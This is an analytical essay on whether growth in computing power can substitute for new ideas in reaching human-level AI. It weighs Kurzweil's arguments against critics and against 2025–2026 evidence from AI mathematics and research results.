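Kurzweil has also answered critics by pointing out that software improves. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he compared a speech-recognition program that sold for $5,000 in 1985, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and rather poor accuracy, to what $50 bought when he was writing. The example is good evidence that software improves, but people wrote both programs, so it isn't evidence that computing power produced the improvement.

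### Who had the ideas?

People designed every machine on Kurzweil's curve, with more and more help from computers. The equivalence claim concerns a time when machines will do this work, so extending the curve into that time assumes that this change won't alter the pattern of progress.

*Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) gives an example of how such an assumption can fail. In 2002 people could send two bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and four years later they could send 40. Some forecasters projected that the connection would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann pointed out that sending each bit took great concentration, and that making it easier would require far more knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain processes. The projected gains therefore depended on knowledge that nobody had.

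The historical data do not show what Kurzweil is extrapolating. Steady exponential growth fits Moravec's case, in which a constant number of people do all the research, as well as it fits Kurzweil's equations, in which computers do all of it.

Kurzweil also claims that the growth rate itself rose, which a constant number of people would not explain. If nothing but computers could cause this acceleration, it would favor the explanation based on computers over the one based on people.

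The acceleration itself seems to be real. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied record-setting machines on six measures of performance and cost in storage, communication and computation. Most of the records went back to the nineteenth century. They rejected constant percentage growth on all six measures.

They could not tell which faster curve was right. They tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. On a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra adjustable numbers, the joined exponentials did best on five of the six measures, and Kurzweil's curve did worse than the curve that reaches infinity on four. But the differences were much too small to rank the curves. The curves nearly coincided over the period with data and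 diverged wildly afterward, in the period forecasters care about.

Even a clear winner would not show who had the ideas. In Kurzweil's equations, the percentage growth rate of computing performance is proportional to N, the spending on computation. Moravec's people-only case needs just one change to work in the same way. Instead of holding the number of engineers constant, let the rate at which they add knowledge be proportional to their number, E:

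dW/dt = E

Moravec assumed that V = exp(W), so the percentage growth rate of V equals dW/dt, which is E. The growth rate is now proportional to the number of engineers, just as in Kurzweil's equations it is proportional to spending. Each model can therefore produce every curve that Nagy and colleagues tried:

| Spending (in Kurzweil's equations) or the number of engineers (if people do all the research) | Growth of computing performance |
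|---|---|
| Stays constant | Exponential |
| Jumps once to a higher level | Exponential, then exponential at a faster rate |
| Grows exponentially | Double exponential |
| Rises as a fixed power of computing performance | Reaches infinity at a definite date |

The rising growth rate does not favor either model. Any pattern of spending that makes Kurzweil's equations fit the data also makes the people-only model fit equally well if the number of engineers follows the same pattern. Kurzweil explains the acceleration by saying that a more effective technology attracts more resources. This is consistent with both models, because an industry can spend those resources on engineers as easily as on computers.

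Records of spending and staffing don't help decide between the two models, because they fit neither well. Kurzweil's fitted growth rate rose 3.4-fold over the century, so the people-only model implies only 3.4 times as many engineers in 2000 as in 1900. The real increase was surely much larger. According to Yudkowsky, Intel alone put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of processors. So each engineer must have contributed less to the growth rate over time, and Kurzweil's equations have the same problem with spending.

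The people-only model also depends on Moravec's assumption that discoveries multiply one another's effects. If performance were only proportional to knowledge, research staff would have to grow as fast as performance did. Yudkowsky credits the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that "Intel does not employ 343 million people". This counts against the proportional version of the people-only model, but not against the version in the table.

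Production experience could also explain the data. Wright's law holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* reports that this law and Moore's law make equivalent predictions if production grows exponentially, as it does for a wide range of products. Many industries besides computing showed this kind of steady improvement. Most products don't help design their successors, so computers could have improved steadily without helping to design theirs.

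Chipmakers may even have kept the curve smooth on purpose. Nordmann noted that the semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law as its plan and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations, though he knew of no easy way to check. If the industry hired more engineers whenever progress became harder, the record of computing performance would not show the added difficulty.

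Kurzweil can answer that human and machine research were never two separate periods. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, the largest desktop processors had more than two billion transistors, and nobody could have designed one without a computer. On this view, the equivalence claim describes the end of a change that began decades ago. That is a good reply to anyone who imagines a sudden switch from people to machines, but it doesn't make the data more informative, because the curve combines human and machine contributions in unknown proportions.

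Yudkowsky accepts that artificial researchers would change the curve, but he expects them to speed up progress. If engineers working at a constant speed produced Moore's law, much faster engineers should beat it. Kurzweil suggested to him that the trend might stay on schedule because problems would get harder at the same rate as machines got better at solving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. Kurzweil's dates for the period after human-level AI are too late if Yudkowsky is right, and too early if problems get harder faster than machines improve. We can't settle this from the historical curve, because it shows only how fast people, with their computers, solved the problems they had reached.

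The extrapolation problem is therefore the part of the objection that still holds. Kurzweil's argument about software addresses whether artificial scientists will arrive, but not how many ideas each extra unit of computation would then produce. Computer-aided design shows that machines contribute to research, but not that research would advance as fast as computing power if machines did all of it. The equivalence claim might still be true, but Kurzweil can't support it with a century of faster computers, because the record would look the same if people had supplied every idea. Better evidence would have to come from research in which only the amount of computing changes, or from machines that do research on their own.

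## Can more computing power supply the missing software?

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the most promising way to get the software of intelligence is to copy it from the brain. Under this plan, computing power would supply the software indirectly, by giving neuroscientists better scanners and faster simulations.

### Copying the brain

The first step is to scan a brain in enough detail to show every connection between its neurons. Kurzweil thought laboratories could already do this with thin slices of a frozen brain, though far too slowly. He expected that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record the connections from close up.

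Researchers would then work out what each region computes. Much of the wiring within a region repeats, so they would not need to copy every connection. Kurzweil cited Lloyd Watts, who had turned studies of the neurons involved in hearing into a program that located and identified sounds in real time. Once engineers understood a region's method, they could improve it and run it on circuits millions of times faster than neurons.

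Kurzweil estimated how powerful the hardware would have to be by counting connections. He took the brain to have 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection to perform 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

By 2005 Kurzweil was estimating the computing power needed to match the brain from parts of the nervous system that people had already imitated. Moravec had estimated that a billion computer instructions per second could match the image-processing layer of the retina, which weighs 0.02 grams. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second. An estimate based on Watts's hearing program came to about the same figure, and one based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum came to 10^15. Kurzweil settled on 10^16 to be conservative. He thought a copy of a particular person,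 including their memories, might need 10^19.

These estimates assume that the rest of the brain works much as the retina and cerebellum do. Nobody had a program that planned or invented things as people do, so nobody could measure how much computation those abilities take. But on Kurzweil's price curve, an estimate that was a thousand times too low would delay the singularity by only about eight years.

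A more serious limitation is that the 10^16 figure covers only the power needed to run the finished software, not the work of finding it. Kurzweil allowed about ten years for that work, expecting affordable hardware by around 2020 and the software by around 2030.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves thought that understanding the brain would get harder as research advanced, a problem they called the "complexity brake". In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they argued that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so each discovery reveals more to explain. Better scanners would produce more data but would not solve this problem, because understanding depends on new theories, which arrive at irregular intervals.

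Kurzweil replied a week later, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters. There are four different letters, so each one carries two bits, and the genome holds about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that compression would leave 50 million bytes, about half of them for the brain. He had made the same argument in his earlier reply to Lanier on Edge, with a figure of 23 million bytes.

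That is about one bit for every half a million connections in the brain, so the genome can't specify the connections one by one. According to Kurzweil, it specifies processes that begin with random wiring and then organize themselves. Experience adds far more information later, but a machine can learn from experience too.

The biologist Myers had already objected to the genome argument in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He wrote that the genome is only a seed of information that starts a process, and that the many interactions that follow add more. Similarly, a bread recipe can be very short because it lists yeast as an ingredient. It would be much longer if it had to explain how to build the yeast. An embryo already has the chemistry of its cells, but an engineer may have to work out which parts of that chemistry matter.

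Kurzweil answered Myers that he had never proposed building a brain from the genome and wanted only to refute the idea that a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. His argument does that fairly well, and it is also evidence against the idea that every circuit in the brain has its own separate design. But it does not remove the complexity brake, because a short program can still be extremely hard to find. Many of the most important equations in physics fit on one line, and some took centuries to discover.

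### Is understanding the brain even the right goal?

The physicist David Deutsch thought the missing piece was in philosophy rather than neuroscience. His 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, begins by agreeing with Kurzweil that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object. Since the brain is a physical object, a program with human abilities must be possible. But Deutsch thought that nobody in 2012 was any better at writing one than Alan Turing would have been 60 years earlier.

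Deutsch thought that people are distinctive because they create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people guess at explanations and then look for errors in them, rather than extracting them from data. For example, a program can predict tomorrow's high tide by extrapolating from old tide tables. Running it a million times faster would produce the predictions sooner, but would not reveal that the moon pulls on the sea. Deutsch thought programmers could not begin to write a creative program until philosophers had explained how people guess at explanations.

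He also argued from genetics. Since humans can create explanations and apes can't, he wrote, the information behind that ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thought it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. But the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Those genetic differences might mostly have produced a larger brain, in which case they would be evidence for more computation rather than for a missing idea.

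Erik Larson, a computer scientist, made a related argument in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, in The New Atlantis, explains that his argument relies on distinguishing three kinds of inference. Deduction applies rules, induction generalizes from examples, and abduction guesses at explanations for puzzling facts. In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", the police have all the evidence but can't make sense of it. The detective guesses that the killer was an orangutan, and the evidence fits. Larson thinks people make smaller guesses of this kind all the time, even to follow a conversation.

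Older AI programs relied on deduction and newer ones on induction, and in Larson's view neither can produce abduction. In TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, he said that researchers tried to program abduction directly in the 1980s and 1990s but only built another form of deduction. A review from the Independent Institute summarizes his book as arguing that computers don't have human-level intelligence because it requires abduction, which nobody knows how to program.

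The conclusion requires another premise, that a machine can do only what somebody knows how to program. That was already doubtful in 2021. Nobody could write down rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, yet neural networks did it well after training on labeled examples. Larson can answer that recognizing cats is induction, so training might work for that and still fail for abduction. This makes it an empirical question whether training with enough data and computation produces good guesses at explanations.

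### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over the history of AI, general methods that make use of computation have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge.

He gave four examples. In chess, many researchers tried to program what strong players understand, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat champions at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-written descriptions of edges and shapes with networks that learned their own.

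Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. A researcher with a fixed computer can improve a program only by putting more knowledge into it, and this usually helps at first. But within a few more years computers become much more powerful, and a method that can use the extra power overtakes the one that relies on added knowledge. The lesson is bitter because the researchers whose methods are overtaken have spent their careers adding that knowledge.

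Sutton's second lesson, quoted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop trying to build them in and build only the methods that can discover them. If Sutton is right, researchers may not need the detailed understanding of the brain that Allen thought was so far off. But Kurzweil's plan for engineers to recover the brain's methods region by region also looks needlessly indirect, because Sutton expected a learning program to find its own methods.

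Sutton's bitter lesson is much weaker than the equivalence claim. It compares methods that people had already invented. The search program that won at chess would not have learned to recognize speech on a computer a billion times faster. Sutton also chose four fields in which a general method had eventually won, and does not say how many such methods failed. His examples are good evidence that computation makes some ideas much more valuable, but not that it can replace having them.

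### How the software arrived

The capable systems of the 2020s came from training large neural networks, mostly on text. Such a network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. In the main stage of training a language model, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of words. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, the philosopher of science Pietsch points out that the machinery is simple compared with what it achieves. It consists of a vast number of vector and matrix operations, and it starts with no hypotheses about language.

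Brain scans contributed essentially nothing to this. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, little more than a millionth of Kurzweil's figure for a person. So Allen may have been right about how slowly brain science would advance, but its pace mattered much less than he or Kurzweil expected. Neuroscience did help indirectly. Larson credits studies of animal vision with inspiring some early network designs.

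Kurzweil partly foresaw the approach that worked. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that engineers would train massively parallel neural nets to understand language, and that computers would then read all the world's literature. He listed this as one of several possibilities and called copying the brain the most compelling. In his 2024 book, he attributes AI's breakthroughs to "algorithmic innovations and the emergence of big data", supported by ever cheaper computing.

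Training data are easy to overlook in an argument about computation. Larson (2026), in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now*, describes them as a record of what people have already done and interpreted. He means this as a criticism, but it also explains where the software came from, since the training program found patterns that were already in centuries of human writing. The same network trained for just as long on random letters would have learned nothing useful. Go is different because a program can use the rules to determine who won, so it can generate its own data by playing.

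### Dividing the credit

Researchers measure the contribution of algorithms by how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If a new method needs a hundredth as much computation as an old one, each calculation does as much as 100 did before. If the amount of computation also grows 10,000-fold, effective computation grows a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of that growth comes from the added computation and one-third from better algorithms.

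By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling efficiency roughly every nine months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues, 2025) placed models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of ability and used that scale to re-estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

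Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much each removal reduced efficiency. Together these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. Others taken from the literature added another factor of less than 10, leaving more than 99% of the supposed gain unexplained.

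Gundlach and colleagues found most of it when they compared networks of different sizes. Before 2017, the leading language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, compares all the words in a passage at once. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so it hardly shows in small experiments. Once Gundlach's team allowed for this, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the change to transformers.

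An example with invented numbers shows why this makes the credit hard to divide. Suppose that C units of computation with the new design achieve what C^1.2 units achieve with the old one. The new design then saves a factor of

C^1.2 / C = C^0.2

With 10^5 units the saving is 10-fold, and with 10^10 units it is 100-fold. Computation grows 100,000-fold between those two points, but the amount the old design would need to match the results grows a millionfold. The extra factor of 10 would count as algorithmic progress, although nobody had a new idea in the meantime.

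This supports the case for computation, because part of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas was one idea becoming more useful as computing power grew. It also supports the case for ideas, because without the transformer the same computers would have achieved much less, and the shortfall would have grown every year. Each input made the other more valuable, which a percentage split doesn't show.

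### Which predictions of failure have failed?

Allen and Greaves complained in 2011 that AI programs were brittle. For example, a medical program full of detailed knowledge of the human body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. A language model can now answer questions like that without special preparation. Their forecast that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045 is still open, but one of their main reasons for it no longer holds. Deutsch's statement that the field had made "no progress whatever" is also out of date if passing bar exams and writing computer programs from ordinary instructions count as progress.

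Larson's argument about abduction is harder to test, but ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to testing it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that the best AI system scored about half a percent when the test came out in March. The foundation later measured scores of 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

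AI has improved just as quickly at mathematics. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of such a large rise.

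Some researchers think language models still lack a necessary kind of reasoning. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that the models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Its case study is Einstein's path to general relativity, for which there was very little data to learn from. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tests whether models can infer the hidden hypothesis behind behavior they observe and, as its title suggests, concludes that they can't. It was published in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

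The ARC results are hard to reconcile with the view that machines can't form hypotheses at all, because a player that never guessed at the rules of an unfamiliar game would not get far. But the rules of a small game probably come from a fairly limited set of possibilities, such as keys that open doors, whereas Einstein had to come up with a kind of explanation that nobody had used before. The claim that machines can't do that has held up much better than the claim that they can't form hypotheses, partly because benchmarks, which need a known answer or at least a way to recognize one, don't test it.

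Deutsch has since described what would change his mind. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked him to imagine a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. Benchmark results can't show that a model chose its own problem, because the benchmark's writers chose it.

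### What computation did and did not supply

Computation seems to have been the scarcer input for most of this history. Researchers popularized the basic method for training neural networks in 1986, but it took more than two decades of cheaper computing before the method outperformed its rivals at recognizing images and speech. Shulman and Sandberg's premise that researchers would find the software within a couple of decades of getting cheap enough hardware therefore looks much more plausible than it did when Allen was writing. Researchers built today's systems without a theory of the brain or of how people form hypotheses.

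But people supplied the learning methods, the network designs and nearly all the text. The history supports the modest form of the premise, that cheap computing lets human researchers try more things. It does not support the stronger form, that ideas follow from computation, because no one has tested whether adding computers would produce new ideas if researchers stopped having them.

Human engineering still makes a large difference after training. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched, the model scored 63% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays.

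## How well do today's machines turn computing power into new ideas?

A convincing case of a machine turning computation into an idea needs a new and correct result, and known amounts of computation and human help. Announcements by AI companies often lack at least one of these. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model's work was useful but added no new knowledge. It had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the list of problems, had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

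Costs and human help are harder for outsiders to check. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom list complaints by the mathematician Terence Tao about the evidence. Companies announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't disclose what they spent or how many attempts they made, and ten solutions are much less impressive if the company tried 20,000 problems than if it tried 20. A skilled user may also have steered the model with prompts that nobody else has seen.

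Mathematics is the easiest field in which to test the equivalence claim fairly, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check many of its proofs. For the same reasons, the claim is most likely to be true there.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, about a tenth of the total. He wanted problems difficult and interesting enough that a person could publish a solution in a leading journal. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave the models each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture without human guidance or internet access. It had one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

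Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

One of the two solutions concerns coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colors even if every finite piece of it was extremely close to needing only two. Astra disproved this by showing that three colors are enough for the whole network if the pieces are close enough to needing two. The proof cost $218 and took 15 hours.

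Two solutions from 68 attempts at $300 each come to roughly $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider arguably modest for an important open problem. Epoch gave Astra a larger budget than it intended, because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices and Epoch used those of an older model. The failed attempts therefore cost about $550 each rather than $300. With the extra money, Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", but Epoch left that solution out of the score because it cost $405.

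Epoch then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the software around the model. These raised the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to more than $220,000. Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them.

The 14 successful attempts, several of them at the same problem, cost between $47 and $1,384 each and about $4,600 altogether. Around 98% of the money went on attempts that failed. Including those, the average cost was $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, far more than the average of about $330 for a successful attempt.

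Epoch's test meets the three conditions better than any other case here. The Lean proofs are almost certainly correct, nobody had published a solution before, and the costs are public. It is less certain how new the ideas are, since even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Bloom expected solutions to most of these problems to contain important new ideas, but he thought experts would need time to judge. On a first look, he noticed that Astra's six solutions to the coloring problem used three different arguments, so the model did not rely on a single lucky approach.

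People still chose the questions, so Astra didn't have to decide which conjectures were worth $300. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results a proof relies on) is often much harder than proving them. Astra presumably had to find its own lemmas, so it did some of this work.

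### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results.

The most celebrated manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The model's result, if correct, does not prove the hypothesis but rules out zeros in a whole strip, where mathematicians had excluded them only from a region that kept getting thinner. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, says in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that a person who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest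 honors in mathematics.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that customers can buy. That average leaves out failed attempts. If those used as much computation as the successful ones, including them raises the figure to about 32 hours for each of the 372 families, which is still remarkably little. OpenAI has not published which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't tell whether the successes were mostly on easier problems.

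The manuscripts are less certain to be correct than Astra's proofs. At first, only 127 of the 372 main results, about a third, came with computer-checked proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the share as about 42% in late November. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained in writing about ten earlier OpenAI results.

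OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

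Experts have not read all 722 manuscripts, so the fact that only three have been withdrawn is weak evidence that the rest are correct. Some are over 100 pages long, and the writing is often poor. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs that no computer has checked.

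Most of the results appear to have involved little human help. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American's finding that a single AI agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them. The prompt, quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), instructed the model to solve the problem even if it was open. The result on the Riemann hypothesis did not follow this procedure, and people edited its write-up to make it easier to read.

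The model may have chosen some of the questions itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested this because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specialized or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that separates a full researcher from a problem solver, and the outside evidence for the breakthrough is stronger than OpenAI has claimed.

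### When the human share is in dispute

A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI used the same model on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down. OpenAI's agents concluded that it can, with a vortex that tightens and spins faster and faster.

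International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct.

How much people contributed is much less clear. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster asked whether the model had learned from the drafts he and Alpöge had entered into OpenAI's software. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he got no answer about training.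 OpenAI has denied using their work.

Even if OpenAI is right, the rumor helped. A mathematician who hears that a famous problem has been solved learns that a solution is within reach and that it may be worth spending millions of dollars to look for it.

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page proof. In the equations of Kurzweil and others, new knowledge matters because it makes the next discovery easier. A correct proof settles a question even if nobody understands it, but it may not be useful for the next discovery. This could change as mathematicians rewrite the proofs, or if machines can build on them directly. OpenAI says mathematicians have already built on a result that one of its models found in May.

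A major idea about computing also doesn't necessarily improve computers. One of the 722 manuscripts contains a claimed improvement in matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computation in AI. The number of steps in the best known method grew roughly as n^2.37 for an n × n matrix, and the new method reduces this to n^2.25. But thezvi notes that nobody has yet found a case in which it is faster in practice. Under Kurzweil's equation V = c1 × W, computing performance would rise with every such addition to knowledge.

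### Research outside mathematics

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, made smaller discoveries that were more useful to its owner. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, and a second program scores the result. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions, asks the model to change them, and repeats the process. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time.

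AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Google's own language models, which cut their training time by 1%. This is the kind of feedback that Kurzweil's equations describe, but a 1% saving is very little of it. People also did an important part of the work by choosing each problem and writing the program that scored the answers. AlphaEvolve can't work on a question if nobody knows how to score an answer automatically.

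Most research ideas are of that kind, so Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked experts to judge them instead. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers. Some wrote research proposals, and others rated these alongside an AI system's proposals without knowing which were which. The reviewers found the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' and perhaps slightly less feasible.

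In a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned human and machine ideas to 43 researchers to carry out. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed. The scores of the machine's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, enough to erase the machine's lead. An idea that looks original may be untried because it doesn't work.

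The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the studies are a poor guide to what the best models could do by late 2026. They are more useful as evidence that ratings of how promising an idea looks don't measure idea creation well, even when the raters are experts who don't know whose idea it is.

More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work by human researchers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that being able to write the code and run the experiments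 is not enough to produce research that specialists accept.

In biology, the dispute is over credit. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery may still be real, but we can't tell from it how much of the idea came from computation.

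### The laboratories' own research

AI companies are best placed to judge how much their research depends on machines, but they also have a strong stake in the answer. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's staff supervised the work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. No outside organization has measured this.

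Anthropic also found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude took over 26% of the work and did it instantly. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would be about 35% faster (1/0.74). To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation treats the 26% as a share of the time the research used to take, which Anthropic's measure may not be, and it ignores projects that nobody would have started without Claude. But it shows why a rapid rise in the share of work that machines lead need not bring an equally rapid rise in ideas.

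### Do results rise in proportion to computation?

Epoch estimates that its main run cost about $20,000, and it produced two solutions. All the attempts together cost 11 times as much and solved five problems. If the number of solutions had grown in proportion to spending, there would have been about 22. This comparison is rough because Epoch varied the software between attempts and tried some problems more often than others. Adamczewski and Bloom hope that someone will measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

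Researchers have measured this more carefully on problems with known answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues had models attempt the same problems repeatedly and counted how many they solved at least once. On a set of real programming problems, one model solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250, so 250 times the computation solved about three and a half times as many problems. The share of problems solved often rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published a similar curve showing accuracy on a mathematics competition against the computation used for reasoning.

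Curves like these are consistent with Vinge's suggestion that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware, but their logarithmic shape may come from the list of problems as much as from the machine. Suppose a list has ten problems that a model solves once in 10 attempts on average, ten that it solves once in 100, ten that it solves once in 1,000, and so on. Ten attempts at every problem would solve about 8 of them, 100 attempts about 17, and 1,000 attempts about 27. Each tenfold increase in computation adds about ten solutions, because the model has already solved most of the easier problems and the next group is ten times harder.

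Now suppose the model's owner finds a second list just like the first. Ten attempts at every problem on both lists would solve about 15 problems, with twice the computation needed to solve 8. So a company can have logarithmic returns on each problem and still get twice the ideas from twice the computation, as long as it never runs out of fresh problems that are equally good and hard. OpenAI got the results in its October release in roughly this way, by spending a few hours on each of many problems, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort put an enormous amount of computation into one.

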